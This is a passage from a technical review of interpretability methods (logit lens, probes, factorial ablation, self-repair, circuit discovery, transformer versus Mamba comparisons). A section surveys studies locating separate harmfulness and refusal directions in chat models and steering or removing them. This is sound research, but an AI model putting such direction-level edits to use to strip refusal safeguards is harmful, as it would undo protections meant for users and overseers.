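If the later layers only sharpen an answer that earlier layers found, a rise in the probe's reading there does little to show that the network is accumulating evidence. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found signs of this in Llama 3.1 70B. Around the middle of the network, the layers' contributions became much smaller relative to the residual stream and began to strengthen what was already there. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed or on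 the predictions for later tokens, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

The later layers seem to work on the current prediction largely independently of one another. But if they all respond to the same signal from the first half of the network, they contribute no separate evidence and so are not additive routes.

Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models used deeper layers for harder maths problems or for questions with more hops. They used 20 examples for each level of difficulty and averaged over tokens of the answer. Curth and colleagues think such averages can hide real differences, so they restricted their family puzzles to one-word answers and varied only the length of the chain. In some of the larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers to short chains appeared in the logit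 lens several layers before correct answers to long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference.

The difference was clearer after Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the puzzles. Longer chains then took more layers, but the models also failed on chains longer than those in training, perhaps because they had no layers left. The retraining also made family words in general readable much earlier in the network, which shows how far a change in the readout can shift a logit-lens curve. The gap between short and long chains in the same model is harder to explain that way, because both use the same layers and readout.

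These studies suggest that build-up across layers occurs but is mostly modest in general-purpose models, and is strongest in models trained for a task that requires it. Csordás and colleagues saw the same contrast in a few examples, where small models they trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps of a calculation, while a fine-tuned Llama model mostly did not.

### Explaining a smooth rise

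Suppose the logit lens shows the loan model's decision score falling steadily from 0 to −4 between layer 10 and layer 30, for an application that the model rejects. The preference for N has grown smoothly, and at least three processes could be responsible:

| What happens at the last token | New decision probe at each layer | Probe from layer 10, tested at layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment arrives at layer 10, repayment at layer 20 | Improves at both layers | As accurate as at layer 10 |
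| Layer 10 has the full verdict, and later layers amplify it | High from layer 10 onwards | Works, with larger scores |
| Layer 10 has the full verdict, and later layers move it towards the output direction | High from layer 10 onwards | May fall to chance |

The new probe distinguishes the first process from the other two, and the transferred probe distinguishes amplification from a change of code. But a high score for the new probe at layer 10 could also mean that both records reached that layer separately.

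The four versions of each application help to check the timing. At each layer, the researcher subtracts the logit-lens score with patchy employment from the score with steady employment, and does the same for the two repayment records. This cancels any bias the lens has towards Y or N at that layer, provided the bias is the same for all four versions. If the employment effect appears at layer 10 and the repayment effect only at layer 20, the evidence reached the output direction in stages. If both effects grow together in a constant ratio, the curve is more likely to reflect amplification or a lens that works better on later layers.

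## Testing the routes by intervention

If the employment effect appears at layer 10 and the repayment effect at layer 20, the loan model had both records available by layer 20, but it may not have used either. For example, a probe might read the applicant's home town from the last token with 99% accuracy even if changing the town would never change the model's decision.

To test whether a model uses a signal, a researcher changes the internal state that carries it, lets the model compute the rest as usual and checks whether the decision score changes. Editing the text is less precise. Rewriting a sentence about employment changes every signal the network derives from it, while replacing one attention head's output changes only that head's signal and whatever later layers compute from it. Intervening on internal states can therefore separate two routes that depend on the same sentence.

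### Removing each signal, then both

Take an application that the loan model approves. Signal A is what some heads contribute about employment, and signal B is what other heads contribute about repayment. The factorial test takes four runs: one with both signals intact, one without A, one without B and one without either. Suppose the decision scores are 4, 1.5, 2.5 and 0. Removing A costs 2.5, removing B costs 1.5, and removing both costs 4, exactly the sum of the two. Other arrangements give different patterns:

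| Arrangement | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Backup | 4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Both needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Alternating, on average | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When two signals back each other up, either can nearly replace the other. A researcher who removed only one signal at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

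The last row is an average over applications. If a model decides half of them on A alone and half on B alone, it loses everything or nothing on each application when one signal is missing, but the average losses still add up exactly. The fixed-sum test detects this kind of alternation from the model's answers. Here, the losses for individual applications are enough to detect it.

A running tally that adds A and B before the readout would also give additive losses. The researcher can check for this by comparing each later component's output across the four runs. If a component's output changes when A is removed and also when B is removed, both signals have reached it.

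### The choice of scale

The additive scores of 4, 1.5, 2.5 and 0 convert to approval probabilities of 0.98, 0.82, 0.92 and 0.50. Removing A lowers the probability by 0.16 and removing B lowers it by 0.06, but removing both lowers it by 0.48, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. The signals seem to interact, and someone who had only the probabilities might suspect a partial backup.

Converting the score to a probability produces this effect by itself. Probability hardly changes when the score is high, so removing B has little effect while A keeps the score up. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the score from 1.5 to 0, a range where probability changes much more steeply.

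The decision score is the better scale for this question because the layers' contributions to it add up. Counting right and wrong answers can hide this additivity. Chughtai and colleagues describe a toy model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. For the number 12 the score is 0.5, so the model correctly answers yes. Removing either circuit lowers the score to −0.5, and removing both lowers it to −1.5. The losses of 1, 1 and 2 are additive, but the answer is wrong in all three cases. Judged by its answers alone, the model seems to need both circuits, as in the third row of the table.

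Even the backup pattern depends on the scale, since one could stretch the range between 3.8 and 4 until the separate losses added up to the joint loss. The researcher therefore needs to choose a scale, and have a reason for it, before seeing the results.

### What replaces a removed signal

Removing a signal means replacing it with something else, because the network needs some value there to run. Researchers mostly use zeros, the component's average output, or its output on some other text (called resampling). The choice can determine the result. In the sycophancy experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, substituting zeros changed the behaviour but substituting averages did not.

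All three replacements can put the model into states it never normally enters. Zeros may be far from anything the head produces. An average of steady and patchy employment signals may lie between the two, where no real application falls. A resampled output is realistic by itself but can clash with the rest of the state. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared the three on a head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where that head did most to raise the logit of the correct next token. The final vector became shorter on 91% of these tokens with resampling, on 99% with averages and on all of them with zeros. For another head, replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, although the head had been supporting that token.

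For the loan model, a good replacement would be the same heads' output on a copy of the application with a neutral employment sentence. Using a copy with a patchy employment record would reverse the signal instead of removing it.

The result of removing both signals is the hardest to interpret, because this intervention moves the model furthest from its usual states. If performance collapses, the model may have lost two signals that backed each other up, or the intervention may have damaged it. Removing pairs of unrelated signals of similar size gives a baseline for such damage.

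*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising puts a disrupted signal into a normal run to test whether the signal is necessary. Denoising puts the normal signal back into a disrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. In the backup pattern, noising A lowers the score by only 0.2, but denoising A in a run without either signal raises the score from 0 to 3.8. The four runs of the factorial test cover both interventions.

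### Compensation by later components

If removing component A lowers the score by 0.2, A may have contributed only 0.2, or it may have contributed 2.5 and later components made up for 2.3 of the loss. Researchers distinguish these cases by comparing A's direct effect, which is what it adds directly to the score, with its total effect, which is how much the score changes when they remove A and let later layers respond.

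McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both effects for every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may depend on the missing one. In one example, when the researchers replaced the output of the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and might have encouraged such backups.

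Some of the later MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, also compensated. They normally lower the leading answer's logit, and after the intervention they lowered it less. This reduces the loss but is not a backup route, because these MLPs do not supply the answer. Only the change in layer 20 suggests a second source for the answer, and McGrath and colleagues note that this change made up for only part of the loss.

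Rushing and Nanda studied the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found it in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

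Some of this repair needs no backup component. Removing a head often shortens the final vector, so layer normalisation divides it by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ is the divisor in the intact run and $S'$ the divisor after the removal, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

when no later component responds. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair to this rescaling.

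Rescaling also disturbs the factorial test. Suppose removing either signal in the additive example makes the model amplify the rest by 10%. The score without A is then 1.65 instead of 1.5, and without B it is 2.75 instead of 2.5. The losses from removing each signal alone add up to 3.6, but the loss from removing both is still 4. A researcher might therefore report a weak backup that doesn't exist. Keeping the divisor at its value from the intact run avoids this error.

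### How additive routes recall a fact

The study of factual recall for which Chughtai and colleagues developed their criteria was an early demonstration of additive routes in a real language model. They gave Pythia-2.8b 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found four mechanisms at the last token:

| Mechanism | Source | What it favours in this example | Share of the right answer's logit |
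|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Italy, Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Many countries | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | Italy, but also other countries | 27% |
| MLPs | The state at the last token | Many countries | 30% |

The shares are averages over all the prompts and leave out several components that pushed the right answer down. Italy ranks first because it is the only answer that is both a country and connected to the Colosseum. The model's next two choices were Albania, a country with no connection to the building, and Rome, which has the connection but isn't a country.

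Subject heads are active even when their contribution is irrelevant. One of them still raised the score for "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from.

To avoid compensation, Chughtai and colleagues removed only the direct connection from each mechanism to the output, so later components could not react. The prediction loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the right answer, rose every time:

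| Prompt | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is in the country of" | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| "plays the sport of" | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

All four mechanisms matter, but how much each matters varies widely between questions. These figures are little evidence about whether the mechanisms' effects add, because they come from removing one mechanism at a time and use a scale on which even additive effects don't sum. Removing mechanisms in pairs would not help much either, because when only direct connections are cut, the effects on the logits add up almost automatically, apart from the rescaling.

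Additivity therefore depends on whether the mechanisms compute their contributions separately. The researchers tested this by moving the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one athlete into a prompt about another. On average this did not make the model worse at naming the sport, so these heads apparently carried little information about the athlete. For countries, the same swap slightly reduced the model's preference for the right answer.

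The separation was weaker in the larger Pythia-6.9b. A head that read only the words "plays the sport of" favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, because information about the athlete had already moved to those words. When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the name, the head stopped favouring the right sport. Some of the evidence from the two sources had therefore been combined before the final addition.

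### Composed and direct routes

A two-step question, such as "When was this book's author born?", has the form $g(f(x))$, where $x$ is the book's title, $f$ finds the author and $g$ finds the author's birth year. A model can answer by a composed route, which computes the author's name as an intermediate step, or by a direct route from the title to the year.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the intermediate answer in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. They used the logit lens on 12 kinds of questions, keeping only examples where the model could do each step separately and both together. For questions that asked for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. For questions about the birth year of a film's director, no sign of the director appeared. Results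 also differed between questions with the same structure, such as adding 10 and doubling versus adding 100 and doubling.

The direct route was more common where the model's word vectors offered a shortcut from input to answer. For each kind of question, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted one translation from the inputs' starting vectors to the answers' output vectors and measured how well it worked. The quality of this fit explained 65% of the variation in how visible the intermediate answer was, and better fits went with less visible intermediate answers. Visibility was only weakly related to accuracy, so both routes seem to work.

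They also found that the intermediate answer was either prominent or hardly visible in 82% of individual examples. The measure exaggerates this split, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears that the model uses one route at a time. The measure is the reciprocal of the intermediate answer's best rank at any layer, so first place gives 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1. They counted values of at least 0.5 as high and values below 0.1 as low. The vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, but only ranks 3 to 10 fall between these cutoffs.

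A visible intermediate answer may play no part in producing the final one. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge this and report an intervention that supports their reading of the logit lens. The full factorial test would be more informative. If replacing the author's name with another author's changes the predicted birth year to match, the model uses the composed route. If the year stays the same, the direct route is enough for that question, though the composed route might be available as a backup.

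### Different circuits and different mechanisms

Before removing two routes, a researcher has to find them. Automated methods search for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task on its own. Different sets of connections may perform the same computation, so the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 may not be separate routes, even though they look like it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which the input contains "A B C D" and later "A B C", and the model has to continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for different bands had clearly different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, which might suggest that the models copy rare and common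 tokens in different ways.

The evidence was against this. Connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most bands shared achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Internal states from one band worked in another. When the researchers repeated the search within a single band, they again found different circuits that did the same job. The search seems to pick one of many adequate sets of connections, partly by chance.

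A failure to find different mechanisms is only convincing if the method could have found them. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer when given another. In six of these networks, directly removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different ones, and the same search and comparison then found different circuits and different functions. The main test could still have missed advantages smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. It also treated each head and MLP as a unit, so it could not detect separate computations at different token positions or inside one component.

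How researchers test a circuit also matters. Many keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even connections the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. With so many extra connections, nearly any circuit can seem to work on any input.

The opposite mistake is to take one circuit for one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports searches in Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, on questions about which object is in which box, and on an equal mixture. The scores show how much of the full model's performance each circuit reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it:

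| Circuit found on | Score on arithmetic | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic and box circuits each fail on the other's task, but a single circuit found on the mixture does well on both. Of its connections, 98% also appear in at least one of the other two circuits, so the search had mostly merged two existing mechanisms.

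The same study compared 136 pairs of variants of a single task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. In 43 pairs each variant's circuit worked on the other variant, in 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 pairs neither did. The median overlap in connections was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45 for the three groups, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Overlap therefore poorly predicts whether one circuit can do another's job, and testing each circuit on the other variant's examples is much more useful.

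Shared connections also complicate the factorial test. If circuits A and B overlap, removing A also removes part of B, so the score without A no longer measures what B can achieve alone. The researcher has to remove only the connections unique to each circuit and treat the shared ones as a third part.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, so a probe that identifies such requests may be detecting either a signal that the request is harmful or a signal that the model is about to refuse. Harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together, so the informative cases are the model's mistakes, where it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

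Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these mistakes to separate the signals in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They read the internal state at two places. The first was the last token of the user's instruction. The second was the last of the template tokens that follow it, which mark the end of the user's turn. At each place and layer, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average the states for the mistakes were closer to:

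| Request | End of the instruction | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to harmful, refused | Closer to harmless, accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to harmless, accepted | Closer to harmful, refused |

At the end of the instruction, the states mainly reflect whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, they mainly reflect how the model will respond, though in Llama 2 this pattern appeared only in the later layers.

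The researchers then defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests at the first place. They defined a refusal direction as the difference between the averages for refused and accepted requests at the second. Adding either direction to the states of harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, so the two have almost the same effect by this measure.

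The reply-inversion test separates the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions by changing what "No" means. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A stronger harmfulness signal should therefore lead to "Certainly", while a general tendency to refuse should still lead to "No". When they added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, Qwen2 increasingly answered "Certainly", but when they added the refusal direction, it mostly kept answering "No". They found similar results in the other models.

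This is good evidence about the harmfulness direction, because it makes the model refuse in one setting and say "Certainly" in the other, which a simple preference for refusal phrases could not do. The result for the refusal direction is less conclusive. If that direction slightly raised the model's estimate of harm but also strongly favoured the word "No", the second effect would hide the first. A version of the question where neither answer resembles a refusal would help rule this out.

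The results don't show two independent routes to refusal. More likely, the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction feeds into the refusal signal at the template, and other features of a request can also trigger refusal. That would explain why models sometimes refuse requests they represent as harmless. One could test the link between the two signals by adding the harmfulness direction at the end of a harmless instruction and measuring how much the refusal signal grows at the template.

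### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Zhao and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Llama 2 it averaged only about 0.1, but this is only weak evidence that the signals are separate.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found directions that differ in angle but have similar effects. They computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, and requests with missing information. The similarity between directions ranged from 0.92, for hate speech and help with crimes, to −0.06, for missing information and harmless requests that sound harmful. Yet adding any of these directions made the model refuse more, with nearly the same balance between refusals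 of harmful and harmless requests. The directions mostly changed the style of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to short expressions of confusion.

Joad and colleagues explain this similarity with sparse autoencoders, which break an internal state down into many features, few of them active at once. The categories shared a core of refusal features and also had more specialised ones. However, part of the similarity could come from the strength of the intervention. When a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions no longer show up in the refusal rate. Some of the categories unrelated to safety did respond more gradually.

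Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Let $r$ and $v$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Removing the component of a state $x$ along $v$ leaves its component along $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \left(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\right) = r \cdot x$$

But this holds only at the site of the intervention. Suppose a state has a component of 3 along $v$ and 1 along $r$, and the next layer adds half of the $v$ component to the $r$ component. In the normal run, the $r$ component grows to 2.5. If the researcher removes the $v$ component first, the $r$ component stays at 1.

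Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that intervening on one direction related to refusal weakened a second, perpendicular one in later layers. The same happened when they swapped the two directions.

They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $r$ and $v$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

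$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v)$$

where $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the state at layer $l$ when the researcher removes $v$ throughout the network. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other is present, even through later computation. Wollschläger and colleagues could find pairs of refusal-related directions that came close to this, but only by making it an explicit goal of the search.

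Cosine similarity complicates the criterion slightly because it depends on the length of the whole state. If $v$ accounts for a tenth of the state's squared length, removing it raises the cosine with $r$ by about 5%, even when the component along $r$ hasn't changed. The criterion also covers only the two chosen directions. A later component could read both and write its result along a third direction, so that the decision depends on their combination even though neither has changed the other. The factorial test on the decision score can detect this. For refusal, the researcher can run it on harmless requests by adding neither signal, each one separately, and both, at strengths low enough that the model doesn't already refuse every time.

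## Comparing models with different architectures

The simplest way to test whether a second loan model combines the two records in the same way as the first is to run the same probes on both models and compare the curves. But the curves can differ even if the models weigh the evidence alike, because a curve also depends on how many layers a model has, what those layers contain and where the model stores earlier text.

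### Two models of the same size

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, compared a transformer with Mamba, a state-space model, which replaces attention with a memory of fixed size. Both had about 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same tokeniser and training settings, which removes several of the usual differences between models. Many others remain:

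| | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 56 |
| Contents of a layer | Attention, then an MLP | One Mamba block |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Position encoding | Rotary, inside attention | None |
| Memory of earlier text | Separate entries for every token | A fixed-size state in each layer |
| Features for a cumulative probe on all layers | 131,072 | 229,376 |

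Two Mamba layers have about as many parameters as one transformer layer, so the same layer number can fall at different relative depths in the two models. Layer 20 is 63% of the way through the transformer but 36% of the way through Mamba. A cumulative probe that concatenates all the layer outputs also gets 75% more features from Mamba, so it can overfit more easily.

The two residual streams have the same width, but each model develops its own coordinates during training, so the 500th number in one has no special connection with the 500th number in the other. The transformer's LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the 4,096 numbers before dividing by their spread, while Mamba's RMSNorm only divides by their typical size. If a signal raised all 4,096 numbers by the same amount, the transformer's layers couldn't detect it but Mamba's could, even though a probe on the raw residual stream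 could read it in both.

The models also perform differently on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba 28.0%, although their averages on five other tests were almost equal (67.9% and 68.1%). A probe for the correct MMLU answer would probably do worse on Mamba simply because Mamba does little better than guessing. After 3.5 trillion tokens of training, a newer version, Mamba-2, scored 48.7% and the transformer 50.1%. That pair would be better for studying how the two designs arrive at an answer.

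### Relative depth and its limits

Researchers usually align models of different depths by relative depth, a layer's number divided by the model's total layers. Layer 16 of the transformer then corresponds to layer 28 of Mamba.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 12-layer Pythia transformer with a 24-layer Mamba that had the same tokeniser and training text. They extracted features from both models with sparse autoencoders, then matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. The match was usually at about twice the layer number, so features in Pythia's layer 6 usually had matches near Mamba's layer 12.

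The best correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Mamba had twice as many layers, and so twice as many candidate features, which made a high correlation a little easier to find. Most of the strongest matches were simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The evidence for alignment is therefore strongest for the simple features, which probably matter least to a decision.

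Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found a similar alignment without autoencoders in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*. They took 10,000 tokens and listed each token's ten nearest neighbours in the residual stream of a transformer and of a Mamba model. The two models' lists for a token overlapped heavily at the same relative depth.

Relative depth works less well when a model's layers are of different types. Waleffe and colleagues also built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 MLP layers and four attention layers. If the loan decision depended on an attention head fetching the employment record, the record could arrive only at one of those four attention layers. The depth at which a probe's curve peaked would then depend on where the designers had put them.

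Even ordinary transformers do not agree on the best depth. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested nine language models on 24 text-classification tasks, with probes at eight places inside every layer. The best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The best place within a layer was almost always the output of the second normalisation step, just before the MLP, and never the residual stream at the end of the layer. (In 15 vision models, it was most often inside the MLP.)

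The place can even change which model seems better. These are average accuracies, in %, for two of the nine:

| Place read | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, last layer | 57.6 | 58.9 |
| Residual stream, 60% depth | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Second normalisation step, 60% depth | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Best place for each model | 61.6 | 61.3 |

The Llama model leads by 1.3 points at the last layer but trails by 0.3 when each model is probed at its best site. Odonnat and colleagues chose the best sites using the test scores, so the 0.3-point difference means little, but Llama's 1.3-point lead has clearly disappeared. The second normalisation step mostly rescales the residual stream after attention, so its advantage probably comes from making the information easier for a linear probe to use.

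### State-space models

Attention lets a transformer go back to any earlier token. A state-space model instead carries a state from one token to the next and updates it as it reads. In Mamba, each layer computes

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t \qquad y_t = C_t\, h_t + D\, x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. $A$ is negative, so the factor in front of the old state lies between 0 and 1. The step size $\Delta_t$ controls how much the layer forgets and how much it writes. With a step size near zero, the state passes on almost unchanged. $B_t$ determines where the new input goes in the state, and $C_t$ determines which parts of the state reach the output. The model computes all three from the current token, while $A$ and $D$ stay fixed after training.

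Suppose one number in the state is +2 after the employment sentence, and the neutral text that follows doesn't change it. At the repayment sentence, the step size is 1, $A$ is −0.1 and the new input contributes −3. The layer keeps 90% of the old value, so the state becomes 1.8 − 3 = −1.2. The architecture therefore provides the mechanism for running accumulation.

Mamba's fixed-size state doesn't force the model to combine the cues. The layer could store employment in one number of the state and repayment in another until $C_t$ reads both at the last token, which would be late pooling from a fixed-size memory. The architecture does require the employment record to remain somewhere in the model's memory until the model uses it. A probe that finds the record in Mamba's state between the two sentences therefore shows only that the model still stores it. In a transformer, the tokens between the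 sentences need not contain the record.

Most probes read the residual stream, which receives each layer's output, rather than Mamba's recurrent state. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also probed the residual stream. In the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the state of one layer contains 8,192 × 128 numbers, just over a million, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream. The state could hold a running verdict that doesn't appear in the output at every token, because $C_t$ may not read that part of the state until the model has to answer. A flat curve from layer outputs is therefore weak evidence against accumulation in Mamba.

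The transformer's memory grows with the text. For each token, every layer stores a key and a value totaling 8,192 numbers, so the memory is as large as the Mamba-2 state after 128 tokens and nearly five times as large for an application of 600 tokens. Keys help attention heads find a token, and values contain what the heads copy from it.

A signal can also be easier to read from one part of a Mamba layer than from another. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, probed Falcon-Mamba-7B for whether a request was harmful. They matched harmful and harmless requests in wording and structure, so that a probe with only surface features had an AUC of 0.54. Probes on the layer's components gave:

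| Component | AUC |
|---|---|
| Step size, Δ | 0.95 |
| Where to write, B | 0.79 |
| What to read, C | 0.78 |
| Output of the whole block | 0.99 |

Component size may explain part of the difference. Mamba has a step size for every channel, but B and C each have only as many numbers as one channel's state, so their probes had fewer inputs. The table has no row for the carried state $h_t$, so it doesn't show how well that state retains the information that a request was harmful.

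### One token late

Mamba and a transformer can store information at different tokens even when both follow the same procedure. Wang and colleagues studied induction, in which a model predicts token B after token A because the pair A B appeared earlier in its input.

In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, a second head attends to the position after the earlier A, which holds B, and raises B's logit. In the 24-layer Mamba, a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, did the first step. Wang and colleagues replaced the inputs to the most important layer one position at a time and found that the prediction depended mainly on the token after B. The layer wrote the pair into its state there, even though both tokens were already available at B.

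They saw the same one-token delay in an early look at the task with John, Mary and the flowers, and don't know why it occurs. If the researcher probes both loan models only at the full stop after "missed three payments", the cue may seem to be missing from Mamba's state when it would appear one token later. Adding a few identical, neutral tokens after each cue sentence and probing at every one would show whether the cue is delayed or absent.

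### How the two designs weigh old evidence

The designs also differ in how easily they learn to weigh evidence from different times. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied models that estimate a fixed quantity from noisy observations. Because the quantity doesn't change, an ideal observer gives old and new observations the same weight.

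The analysis starts with simplified one-layer models. Attention without its usual softmax step does best by giving equal weight to every observation in a recent window. A state-space model does best with weights that shrink exponentially with age. The state-space model makes smaller errors overall, although equal weights sound closer to the ideal. The simplified attention layer can't adjust to how many observations it has seen. If its window covers 300 observations and only 30 have arrived, its estimate is about a tenth of the right size. A shorter window would fill sooner but average out less noise.

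For a single quantity with signal and noise of equal variance, their formulas give a best window of 300 observations over 10,000 steps. The total squared error then exceeds the ideal observer's by about 200 for attention and 173 for the state-space model.

Real models are more flexible, so Arda and colleagues also trained single-layer versions of a Llama-type transformer and Mamba-2. When the ideal weights were equal, Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's excess error. When the ideal weights decayed exponentially, the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's. Both gaps largely closed when the researchers gave each model starting weights that favoured the pattern it had handled worse, without changing either architecture. The architectures therefore differ much more in which patterns they learn easily than in which they can represent.

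A bias towards recent evidence, like the one in the letter-counting study, could therefore have different causes in different architectures. In a Mamba model, it could come from the decay that the model's memory learns most easily. A transformer tends towards flatter weights in these tests, so the same bias would need another explanation, such as a tendency learnt from ordinary text.

Attention is better suited than a state-space model to looking up a particular item. In another test, each observation carried one of several labels, and the model had to find the most recent one with a given label. As the number of labels rose from 8 to 128, the smallest transformer that did well stayed between 10 and 24 units wide, while the required width of Mamba-2 grew rapidly. A transformer can use attention to retrieve the right token once the target is specified, whereas a state-space model has to keep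 every candidate in its state in case it is needed later. Waleffe and colleagues saw a similar weakness in full-size pure Mamba models, which had difficulty looking up numbers in a phone book.

State-space models such as Mamba have limited access to earlier text, so a question about boxes should be much harder for them when it comes after the text than when it comes before. If Mamba holds the contents of all seven boxes at the end, this may be because of that limited access rather than because it reasons about boxes more thoroughly than a transformer.

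### Four models that refuse differently

Transformers that give similar answers can still differ. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines what four chat models rely on when they refuse a request, and at what point the refusal becomes fixed. It builds on the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

For three of the models, the test exchanged internal states between matched requests and measured how far the refusal signal moved. It then exchanged only the part of the state that encoded moral content, or only the part that encoded harm, and measured what share of the full movement remained. The same exchange also moved the model's moral judgement of the request, which served as a comparison:

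| Model | Moral content: refusal | Moral content: judgement | Harm alone: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

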